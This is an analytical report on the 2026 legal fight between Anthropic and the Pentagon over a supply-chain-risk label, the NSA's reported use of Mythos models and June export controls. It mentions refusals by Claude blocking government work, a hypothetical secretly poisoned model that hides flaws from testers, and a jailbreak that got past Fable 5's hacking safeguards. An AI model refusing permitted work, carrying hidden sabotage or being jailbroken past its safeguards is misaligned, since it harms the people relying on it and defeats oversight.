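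Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit. He argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the military faces "operational uncertainty" when the supplier of a critical AI system reserves control over lawful uses of it. This argument does not depend on sabotage, because a supplier that openly enforces its own rules can still fail the military at a critical moment.

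### Anthropic's access to deployed models

Anthropic answered the technical claims with declarations from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, and its chief science officer. The government did not dispute their statements about the technology.

Anthropic gives a finished model to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers then test it with prompts that resemble the work it will do, and compare its behaviour with set baselines and with human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. Once installed, the model cannot degrade or change by itself. Anthropic cannot alter the model, shut it down or see what the Pentagon types into it. Any change requires a new model, which the Pentagon can decide not to install.

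Anthropic made the same point to the appeals court in April, as MLex's *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* reports.

The government's argument changed as this evidence came in. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later he filed a second declaration that dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer the government's lawyers were telling Lin that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and that the danger was "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would deliver a new version it had secretly trained to misbehave.

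Poisoning is a more plausible danger than live interference because it doesn't require access to the Pentagon's systems. Testers can only sample a model's behaviour, and a supplier could try to hide bad behaviour from them. But the Pentagon gave Lin no evidence that its tests would miss poisoning, and it did not claim to have found tampering when it audited the Anthropic technology it already had. It also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The same worry therefore applies to every AI supplier, and the Pentagon singled out Anthropic only because it trusted the company less.

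All this evidence concerned models installed on Pentagon systems. No one has reported where the NSA ran Mythos Preview. If its analysts used the model through Anthropic's service, the company could have cut them off at any time. In that case, the NSA would have accepted the risk that Michael described in his memo and that the government later stopped raising.

### Lin's ruling of 27 August

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public statements, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She rejected the company's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering every agency to stop using its products.

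She also found that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk. In her view, Congress wrote that law to address covert acts and hacks by an adversary, and a supplier that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary. She found no "articulable basis" for thinking that Anthropic would secretly sabotage anything.

The Pentagon had also skipped steps meant to prevent a hasty designation. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but the six identical letters he sent to congressional committees discussed no alternatives. The Pentagon's own regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, through whom Hegseth controls the NSA. That official was best placed to know what the NSA wanted from Anthropic, but Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote the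 assessment instead, while he was negotiating with the company.

### Where Mythos appears in the ruling

Lin mentioned Mythos in three places. In her introduction, she wrote that the government was "even now" discussing collaboration on the model in many sensitive areas. She listed this among conduct that did not fit "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur".

Lin's account of the facts is more detailed and comes mostly from Ramasamy, who described Anthropic's dealings with officials over the model. She added that, according to news reports, the White House budget office was setting up protocols for agencies to use Mythos, and the NSA and NASA had begun deploying it. She wrote that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would collaborate with "a company believed to pose an intolerable national security risk".

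The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California mentioned the NSA only in this passage. Lin was repeating press reports that Anthropic had filed as exhibits, so her ruling does not independently confirm that the agency used the model. The passage is part of her account of undisputed facts, but she wrote only that the reports "indicated" the NSA's use. She did not say what the agency was doing with Mythos or who had approved it.

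The government's failure to explain itself counted against it, because a party that offers no evidence on a point usually loses that point. It may have kept quiet because the NSA's work is secret. But it could have asked to show the judge classified evidence in private, or given the explanation Michael had already made public on 12 May, that agencies were using Mythos to find and patch flaws.

The third mention comes in a backup argument. Courts sometimes apply a more lenient free speech test when the government acts as an employer or a customer, in which the judge weighs the speaker's rights against the government's practical interests. Lin thought this test did not apply, because Trump and Hegseth had gone far beyond ending a contract, but she wrote that Anthropic would win under it anyway. One reason was that the government's conduct contradicted its stated fear at three points. Before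 the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential. Just after it, Michael had told the company that a deal was close. Since then, the White House had discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, though Lin did not mention the NSA here.

NASA's case shows a limit of this evidence. The agency ended at least some of its access to Anthropic's products soon after Trump's directive, but by April it was reportedly deploying Mythos. Lin's own injunction had blocked the directive by then, so NASA was not defying an order, though it had presumably chosen to use the model.

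### The evidence of pretext

Lin concluded that the Pentagon's stated reasons for the designation "appear pretextual". She did not rely on Mythos for this finding.

Her main evidence was the order of events. Hegseth publicly directed his department to designate Anthropic on Friday 27 February. Michael wrote the justification on the next business day, and the formal designation followed almost immediately. No agency had documented a supply chain concern about Anthropic in several years of working with it. The Pentagon's supporting records all dated from 2 or 3 March or from the lawsuit itself, except for a contractor's report of 26 February, which contained no evidence of the supposed risks. Lin also cited the skipped procedures and the switch in the alleged risk from live interference to poisoned updates.

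Lin then turned to an email of 4 March in which Michael told Amodei that the two sides were "very close", two days after he had called the company hostile and an unacceptable threat. She wrote that the email reinforced her finding but was "not necessary" to it.

Michael's email weakens the government's claim that Anthropic might secretly poison its models more than it weakens the complaint that Anthropic's terms were too restrictive. A new contract could have fixed restrictive terms, so it would have been reasonable to keep negotiating over them. But no contract would have protected the Pentagon from a company that might poison its models whatever it signed. Michael's willingness to make a deal suggests that he was worried about the terms.

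Mythos could not have served as the same kind of evidence as the email. A court reviewing whether an agency acted reasonably looks mainly at the information the agency had when it decided, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview five weeks after the designation. The constitutional claims allow a wider range of evidence, so the court could consider Mythos in its free speech analysis. Lin would almost certainly have reached the same result if the NSA had never used the model.

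### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

The appeals court heard the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (No. 26-1049), on 19 May. Two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth. Katsas worried that Claude was "still unpredictable", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach", according to Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog.

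The judges divided the same way in September. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude posed a risk. He gave three main reasons. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing certain tasks. Those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing work for government users. And the dispute over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

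The case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so as to "deny" its function, whereas section 3252 refers to "an adversary". Anthropic argued that the law was about hostile states and other bad actors. The majority instead used ordinary definitions, in which "manipulate" means to skilfully arrange, operate or control, and "deny" means to decline to grant or allow. Neither definition requires a bad motive. The majority wrote that it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

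On this reading, a company that trains its model to refuse a task has manipulated the product so as to deny its function. That could describe almost every major AI developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. The remaining safeguard is that the Secretary must find an exclusion necessary to protect national security, but the majority thought courts should give the Pentagon "more deference" on that question, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in the case, called the decision a "troubling precedent" for defence contractors.

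Anthropic's argument that it had no kill switch did not persuade the majority. Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Lin had answered the same concern by noting that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it. Both points are sound within limits. Testing protects the Pentagon from a bad update, but if Anthropic's newer models all came with restrictions the military could not accept, the Pentagon would have to choose between those restrictions and an ageing model.

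The majority's summary of its reasons concerns Claude and mentions neither Mythos nor the NSA. Bot Mutiny's fairly detailed account of the ruling does not report any discussion of them either. The government's use of Mythos would have mattered less under the majority's definition than it did to Lin, because officials who think Anthropic puts unwelcome restrictions on its products could easily still want to use Mythos, while it is hard to see why they would if they thought the company was a saboteur.

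Hegseth's refusal on 3 June to reconsider the designation makes the Pentagon's position more awkward. He had sent Anthropic the supporting documents on 19 March and received a response. By the time he refused, Axios had been reporting for more than six weeks that the NSA was using Mythos Preview. He could therefore have taken the NSA's experience with the model into account, which he could not have done in March.

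### Henderson's dissent

Henderson thought Anthropic did not fit the definition of a supply chain risk. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it covers only "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She also relied on the law's history, which in her view showed that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors", not honest suppliers that openly enforce their contracts.

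She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk becoming a national security threat itself.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, wrongly reports that Henderson argued Anthropic fell within the definition, which was the majority's view. CCIA and Bot Mutiny both quote her saying the opposite, so a "not" is probably missing from the summary.

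### How far the two courts disagree

The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, which has the narrower definition. Congress had also given the D.C. Circuit sole authority to review exclusions under section 4713, so Lin could not rule on that designation, and her decision did not bind the appeals court.

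The courts disagreed about the government's motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Lin had rejected that explanation because Anthropic had worked under similar restrictions for two years without trouble, and the threat of a designation came only after the dispute became public. Part of the difference may come from the orders each court was reviewing. Lin was also judging Trump's and Hegseth's posts, which attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and called it a "radical left, woke company", while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the more soberly worded exclusion.

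| Question | Lin, on section 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, on section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the definition require hostile or covert conduct? | Yes | No |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did the Pentagon have to give notice first? | Yes, as it had shown no urgency | No, it could give notice afterwards |
| Did it deal properly with milder measures? | No sign that it considered any | Yes, a "clean break" was reasonable |
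| What part did Mythos play? | A minor one, in the free speech analysis | None in the majority's summary of its reasons |

### Replies to the contradiction argument

The government did not explain its interest in Mythos to Lin, though it could have offered some good explanations. One is that a tool for finding software flaws is very different from a model built into military operations. An analyst can run Mythos Preview on a separate computer and check each flaw it reports. The analyst loses some time if the model refuses a request or stops working, whereas people may die if Claude refuses a request while soldiers are relying on it.

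The government had already made a similar distinction in March, when it told Lin that contractors could still use Claude as a coding tool. It added that the Pentagon could forbid this in some other way, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

This reply works well for the NSA's reported tests on Microsoft software, but less well for the tests of highly sensitive government systems. A real saboteur could do serious damage with a model that finds those systems' weak points, and could also have it leave the worst flaws out of its report. The Financial Times reported in June that Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA. If that is right, the agency was trusting the company's staff as well as its software.

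The reply also weakens the Pentagon's case for a broad ban, because if the department can separate safe uses of Anthropic's models from dangerous ones, it could have banned only the dangerous ones. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could avoid the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of Claude. Exempting one agency is much easier than that, so the NSA's use suggests that the Pentagon could have chosen a narrower ban but doesn't prove that one would have worked everywhere.

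A second reply is that the White House, NASA and the budget office may have wanted Mythos because they disagreed with Hegseth, so their interest is weak evidence of what he believed in March. This is a good answer to much of Lin's evidence, which concerned talks between Anthropic and the White House, but it is weaker for Trump's own directive, since the White House works for him.

This reply is also weaker for the NSA, which Hegseth commands. He may not have known the agency was using Mythos before Axios reported it, but he had plenty of time to stop it afterwards, and there is no public sign that he did. The reply fits Michael even less well. He wrote the memo that called Anthropic a threat, and in May he spoke publicly about using Mythos to find and patch flaws, while insisting that the company would not be a Pentagon vendor. He evidently saw no conflict between the two positions, presumably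 because he accepted some version of the first reply.

A government can also need something from a supplier it does not trust. Countries buy fuel from unfriendly neighbours, for example, and their need increases the risk because it gives the supplier more power over them. In April, Mythos Preview was better at writing exploits than any known rival, so the NSA may have decided that it was worth the risk. This is a partial answer to Amodei's complaint in February that the Pentagon was calling Claude both a risk and essential.

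An agency's need for a tool can justify relying on an unreliable supplier, since the tool is useful now even if it might disappear next month. But need is a poor reason to use a saboteur's model, because a poisoned model could do more harm than a sound one does good. An agency could reduce that danger by testing the model and isolating it. But the Pentagon had already tested Claude before installing it, and if testing was good enough for Mythos, the department would have to explain why it was not good enough for Claude.

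The NSA's use of Mythos in April is weak evidence of what Hegseth thought on 3 March. Officials may have believed the warning at first and changed their minds when they saw what Mythos could do or learned how little access Anthropic had. The Defense Production Act threat and Michael's email are better evidence of motive because they date from within about a week of the designation.

The contradiction argument is therefore strong against the claim that Anthropic is a likely saboteur, which section 3252 required and the Pentagon had the most trouble defending. It has little force against Thayer's claim that the company's restrictions make it an unreliable supplier for military operations. The NSA could be right to want Mythos for hacking while the rest of the Pentagon was also right to want a different supplier for the work Claude had been used for.

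### The appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case en banc, meaning before all its active judges. The company argued that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A week later the former defense secretary Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians filed briefs supporting Anthropic, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

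Courts seldom grant such requests, but two writers for the legal site Lawfare thought Anthropic had a good case. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive branch, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction. The request was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November.

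Lin's case was also likely to continue. The government had appealed her temporary March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. After her August ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal again. Lin had refused to suspend her permanent injunction even for a week, noting that the government had been under the temporary one for five months without identifying any harm.

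The outcome in the D.C. Circuit could change how much the NSA's use of Mythos matters in court. If the majority's reading stands, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic without claiming that the company is hostile. If the full court adopts Henderson's reading, the Pentagon would have to defend a claim of deliberate subversion, and would probably have to explain why the NSA was using the most powerful model from a company suspected of sabotage.

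## White House actions, from the April talks to the June restrictions

Government departments followed several different policies towards Anthropic, although the government defended a single one in court. Civilian agencies dropped Claude within days of President Trump's directive on 27 February, but by April some of them wanted Mythos Preview. The White House negotiated with Anthropic that month. In June the administration imposed export controls that led the company to switch off its two newest models, and parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5.

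### The civilian agencies' withdrawal

In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA) and Anthropic announced an agreement to supply Claude to all three branches of government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how agencies stopped using Claude, based on their alerts and messages.

| Agency | When | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| GSA | 27 February | Suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI platform for agencies |
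| Office of Personnel Management | From 27 February | Blocked access to Claude |
| State Department | From 27 February | Told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor |
| Health and Human Services | From 27 February | Announced that it would disable Claude |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 28 February | Refused a request to authorise a Claude model |
| Treasury | 2 March | Announced the end of all use; the models were gone by the end of the week |
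| Veterans Affairs | 3 March | Suspended access until it received further guidance |
| Homeland Security | Early March | Ordered firewall blocks on Anthropic's tools |
| Commerce | Early March | Removed Anthropic's products from various offices |

The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear warheads, went further and issued stop-work orders to Anthropic.

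These agencies were obeying Trump. State Department staff wrote that the cancellation was "per POTUS", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also cited the president's direction. Nothing in the ruling suggests that any of the agencies had found a security problem in Claude, so their withdrawal adds little to the Pentagon's case that Anthropic was dangerous.

After Judge Rita Lin's injunction took effect on 2 April, the GSA put Anthropic back on its platforms and NASA reportedly began deploying Mythos. But one of Anthropic's partners had switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work, and Lin's August ruling does not record it switching back. There is no public list of the agencies that resumed using Claude.

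### The Barbaccia memo

On 14 April, Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), emailed the technology and cybersecurity chiefs of Cabinet departments under the subject line "Mythos Model Access". Bloomberg reviewed the email and reported on it two days later. The Miami Herald also ran the story, under the title *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*.

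Barbaccia told the departments that OMB was setting up protections that would let them start using Mythos. He was working with AI companies and the intelligence agencies on safeguards "before potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies", and expected to have more information "in the coming weeks". He did not promise that any agency would get the model, give a date, or say how agencies might use it. He also did not describe the modifications, though tighter limits on writing exploits would be an obvious choice for departments that only wanted to check their own systems.

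On 17 April an OMB spokesperson played the email down, saying that there was no policy process on the issue and that "OMB is not giving access to anything to agencies", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026). Barbaccia had only raised the possibility of access in the email, so the statement about access is consistent with it. The claim that there was no policy process is harder to reconcile with the email, unless the work on safeguards was informal or another White House office was leading it.

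The Defense Department was among the recipients of Barbaccia's email. Twelve days earlier, its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, had reissued her order to remove Anthropic's products. Davies may have received the email, since it went to technology chiefs.

### The meeting of 17 April

On the day Bloomberg's story appeared, Axios reported that the White House and Anthropic were discussing terms for agencies to use Mythos Preview. "There's progress with the White House," an administration official said, but none with the Pentagon. The official explained that the Energy Department worried about Chinese attacks on the power grid and had no stake in the argument over weapons. Anthropic's two remaining restrictions, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, hardly affected civilian work.

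The Treasury changed its position the most. Bessent had ended the department's use of Anthropic's products on 2 March. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, he and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, called Wall Street leaders to a meeting and urged them to use the model to look for weaknesses in their systems. The Treasury was also seeking access to the model to find flaws in its own software.

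Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Friday 17 April. The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive" and said the participants had discussed opportunities for collaboration, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Anthropic said the meeting reflected its commitment to working with the government on responsible AI. Neither side announced an agreement. Both statements were on the record, so the meeting is much better documented than the NSA's use of the model.

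Sources told Axios that the next steps would probably involve departments other than the Pentagon. If so, the White House was trying to get Mythos for the rest of the government without first settling Anthropic's dispute with Hegseth. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so those steps would not have covered it, but it reportedly had the model already.

### Which agencies got Mythos Preview

Few agencies can be named with confidence. Besides the NSA and NASA, the Commerce Department's AI centre, CAISI, had been testing the model, Axios reported on 21 April. The civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, did not have it then. There is no public confirmation that the Treasury got the access it wanted.

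By June, several senior technology officials at federal agencies were frustrated that the White House had still not told them whether they could adopt Mythos (Defense One, 2026). The general release Barbaccia had raised in April had evidently not happened. Agencies that dealt directly with Anthropic or were responsible for testing AI models had done better than those that waited for OMB.

The White House also rejected Anthropic's plan to extend access to about 70 more companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Officials were worried about security and computing power. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, and others believed Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors, and they may have feared that more customers would mean slower service for the government. That fear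 would suggest the administration wanted to keep using the model, whatever its lawyers were arguing about Anthropic.

Either the objection did not last or Anthropic found a way to meet it. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access through Project Glasswing by early June.

Meanwhile, White House officials were drafting a policy memo for national security agencies that addressed some of the issues in the Pentagon dispute. The draft urged agencies to use several AI providers to avoid depending on one, according to Bloomberg Law's *White House AI Memo Hits Issues in Anthropic-Pentagon Feud* (2026). This policy could give the Pentagon a reason to replace Claude that did not involve calling Anthropic a saboteur, and an agency like the NSA a reason to keep Mythos alongside other models.

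### The June executive order

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). He had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). Anthropic later said it had worked closely with several government offices as they developed the approach.

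The order creates a category of "covered frontier models", meaning AI models whose hacking abilities pass a threshold. Officials had 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring those abilities and a voluntary scheme for developers. A developer that joins can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly creates no power to require a licence or approval before a model's release.

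Under Trump's order, the NSA's director, Joshua Rudd, decides which models are covered after consulting other officials. He also helps set up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate their searches for software flaws and the release of fixes. Trump thus gave Rudd, who answers to Hegseth, two jobs that would be hard to do well without dealing with Anthropic. The order does not mention the company or the blacklist. The day after the order, Hegseth refused to reconsider the section 4713 designation.

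### The export directive

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against hacking and passed risky requests to an older model, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Commerce Department issued it under national security export controls, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export control powers of this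 kind.

The immediate cause was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that day that researchers had found one for Fable 5, according to PBS. Amazon was a Glasswing launch partner and sold Anthropic's models through its cloud, so it had no obvious reason to want them withdrawn.

In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Officials had reportedly told the company that this release would be the first test of the new executive order. Officials said Anthropic brushed off the first warnings and told them Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the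 White House within 15 minutes. The source also said officials gave no details in the first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Everyone who described the calls was anonymous and had a side to defend, so it is hard to judge who behaved badly.

The jailbreak is better documented, though mostly by Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the government had described only a narrow technique, and only verbally. It said it had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that withdrawing a model used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding set a standard that would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if applied to every company. Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block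 unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

Administration officials said that Amazon and five other companies had opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. In its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic conceded something its first statement had not mentioned, that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But the company reports that every model it tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. It also says that researchers at CAISI, part of the department that imposed the controls, tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The government has not published evidence to the contrary, so Anthropic has the stronger technical argument so far.

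The jailbreak also explains the restriction on Fable 5 better than the one on Mythos 5. Vetted partners had no need to bypass Fable 5's safeguards because they already had Mythos 5, which had fewer. The government may have had a separate concern about foreigners using Mythos 5, but it has not publicly explained one.

The directive probably had causes beyond the feud with Anthropic, since OpenAI also limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the administration's request. OpenAI at first offered a preview only to government-approved partners. The executive order made vetting voluntary but did not stop officials from using other laws against a release that worried them. They did so when the vetting scheme was ten days old and its details were not due until August.

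### The security experts' letter

On Sunday 14 June more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the government to lift the directive. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised their open letter, *On Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, and addressed it to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. The signatories included people from Adobe and Nvidia. Two days later the letter had nearly 150 signatories, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

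The signatories argued that the jailbreak had only let people use Fable 5 to review code for security flaws, which is ordinary defensive work. Users could do the same with GPT-5.5, older Claude models or the Chinese model Kimi, SC Media reported. The signatories said the government was therefore taking a tool from defenders, who would obey the ban, while attackers could keep using the alternatives. They also asked for an "open, scientific and transparent process" for judging future AI risks, according to SecurityWeek. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research".

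Many signatories regularly used competing models, so they were well placed to compare them. Their letter said that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and also that it was dangerous to take the best defensive tools away without good reason. These claims are in tension, because if other models were nearly as good, the ban did less to stop attackers but also harmed defenders less. The spring tests support the claim that other models were nearly as good at finding flaws, but Mythos Preview had a clearer lead at writing exploits.

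The letter was about companies and researchers, and did not show how much the NSA stood to lose. There is no sign that it persuaded the government, and Lutnick later cited Anthropic's commitments as his reason for lifting the controls.

### How parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5

Later in June, Defense One reported that parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5. One of its two anonymous sources said some analysts had received notice that their access would end. An American official had told The Economist's defence editor that the agency's red teams could no longer use Mythos, because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing.

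Red-team testing of internal networks is the only work reported as affected. The sources did not say what the analysts had been doing, how many lost access, or whether any work on foreign networks stopped. Defense One wrote only that the change could disrupt some of the agency's work. Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 three days after its release, so few teams can have come to depend on it unless the NSA had it earlier.

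The loss would have been more serious if it included Mythos Preview, which the agency had been using since at least April. The directive did not cover that model, and Defense One's second source thought the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions. But the official who described the red teams' loss said "Mythos" without specifying a version, and Glasswing had begun with Mythos Preview. The red teams may have already moved to the new model, or they may have lost both. Other parts of the agency probably kept Mythos Preview.

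The ban applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic turned off Mythos 5 for all customers, including Americans, so the NSA's analysts lost access. This suggests that they were using it through Anthropic's service or a commercial cloud, since the company cannot shut down a model installed on the Pentagon's systems. The teams that kept some access may have had a copy on those systems, though no source has confirmed this.

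Emil Michael had warned in March that Anthropic might disable its models while the military was relying on them. In June a military agency lost access to an Anthropic model overnight, but because another part of the government had ordered it. Michael could fairly cite the episode as a reason not to rely on a model that the Pentagon does not host. But Anthropic objected to the order and wanted to restore access, so the episode is not evidence of bad faith by the company.

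The cut-off was also unrelated to the Pentagon's blacklist. The February and March orders, the main ones from Trump and Hegseth, restricted the government's purchase and use of Anthropic's products. The June directive came from the Commerce Department and restricted, by nationality, whom Anthropic could supply. Lin's injunction did not affect it. The section 4713 designation had been in force since March without ending the NSA's reported use of Mythos, and it stayed in force after Commerce withdrew the June controls.

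### The return of access

Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, negotiated with Lutnick and other senior officials. Amodei stayed in the background, which helped reduce friction, people familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that the work had "yielded significant progress", and he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". The approval covered more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies, according to a Semafor report cited in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*.

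Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models", as quoted in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. Anthropic restored access to both models on 1 July.

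No source gives the date the NSA's teams regained access to Mythos 5. If the agency was on the June list, it could have regained access as early as 26 June, and from 1 July the export controls no longer blocked it. In August officials told The New York Times that the NSA had permission to use several versions of Mythos, which suggests the interruption was short.

As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It also promised to assign technical staff to work with government testers, set aside computing power for their research, and join the clearinghouse created by the June order. The company did not name the NSA, but the agency's director has a formal role in both the clearinghouse and the vetting scheme. After a month in which the administration had shut down its best models, Anthropic was more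 closely involved with the government's security agencies than before.

### Relations by December 2026

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration. The White House kept pressing the whole industry. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), officials called in executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading developers in early August and told them that the government would review new models. The government wanted to ensure that nobody could use the models to make biological weapons or break into classified American systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons.

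The reviews remained officially voluntary, but after June developers knew the government could force a model off the market within hours, and few would have felt free to refuse a review.

The Pentagon did not join the truce. Its exclusion of Anthropic remained in place after the September ruling, and the appeals court had not decided whether to rehear the case when Morse wrote on 20 November. No settlement between the company and the department is public.

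No official has announced that the NSA stopped using Mythos when the Pentagon's removal deadline passed on 29 September, or that it received an exemption. Under the June order, the NSA's director decides whether each new Anthropic model is powerful enough to count as a covered frontier model, while his superior, Hegseth, still excludes the company from Pentagon contracts.
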